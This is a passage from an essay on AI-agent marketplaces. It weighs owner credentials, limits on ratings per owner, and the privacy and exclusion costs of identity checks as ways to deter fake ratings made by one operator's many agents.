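An owner credential instead ties an agent to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses such links, along with tools for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. Verifying the owner makes a ban harder to escape, and the owner risks losing more than the deposit because a victim could sue. By the deterrence condition, the marketplace could then ask for a smaller deposit. Reid and colleagues include identity standards for agents in their list of missing infrastructure.

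The marketplace needs to know who owns each agent and also limit what each owner can do. Counting all of an owner's agents as one customer would be better than capping their number, because a cap would hurt a firm with good reasons to run 30 of them. A sale between two agents with the same owner would then add nothing to the seller's rating or its share of a reward pool. Under this rule, if Revenue Cell and its 30 buyers had all had to use their operator's credential, their 6,039 calls would not have raised Revenue Cell's rating or its share of a reward pool.

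A limit on ratings is also more effective than a one-time joining fee, which an operator can spread over thousands of fake jobs. If each owner can rate a seller only once, 30 fake ratings require 30 owners. The operator would have to recruit real people, as sellers did on Taobao. At the commissions paid there, recruiting them would cost far more than opening wallets but would still be affordable. Recruiting strangers would again involve task listings and the risk that someone talks, which would give investigators possible leads.

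### Rented identities, privacy and exclusion

People can also rent out their credentials. A scan at registration shows that a person was present that day, but not who controls the agent a month later. Repeated scans would make renting more expensive, but would also inconvenience honest owners. Ordinary account and card checks don't solve this either, since Michael Smith got thousands of streaming accounts past them. One person can also register several companies, so a marketplace would have to find out who controls each one, which takes far more work than checking that it exists.

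The privacy risks are serious. A person whose iris scan is stolen can't change their iris the way they would change a stolen password. Kenya suspended Worldcoin's registrations in August 2023, and in March 2024 Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data. Owner credentials also let a marketplace link all of an owner's agents and record everything they buy. A law firm's data purchases might reveal which cases it is preparing.

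Some honest people could not get a credential because they lack identity documents, live far from a scanner or refuse to be scanned. A student selling a one-cent service might reasonably decide that a business check isn't worth the trouble. A marketplace could let agents without credentials trade freely but leave their purchases out of its ratings and reward pools. An honest new seller whose first 20 customers had no credentials would then appear to have no customers.
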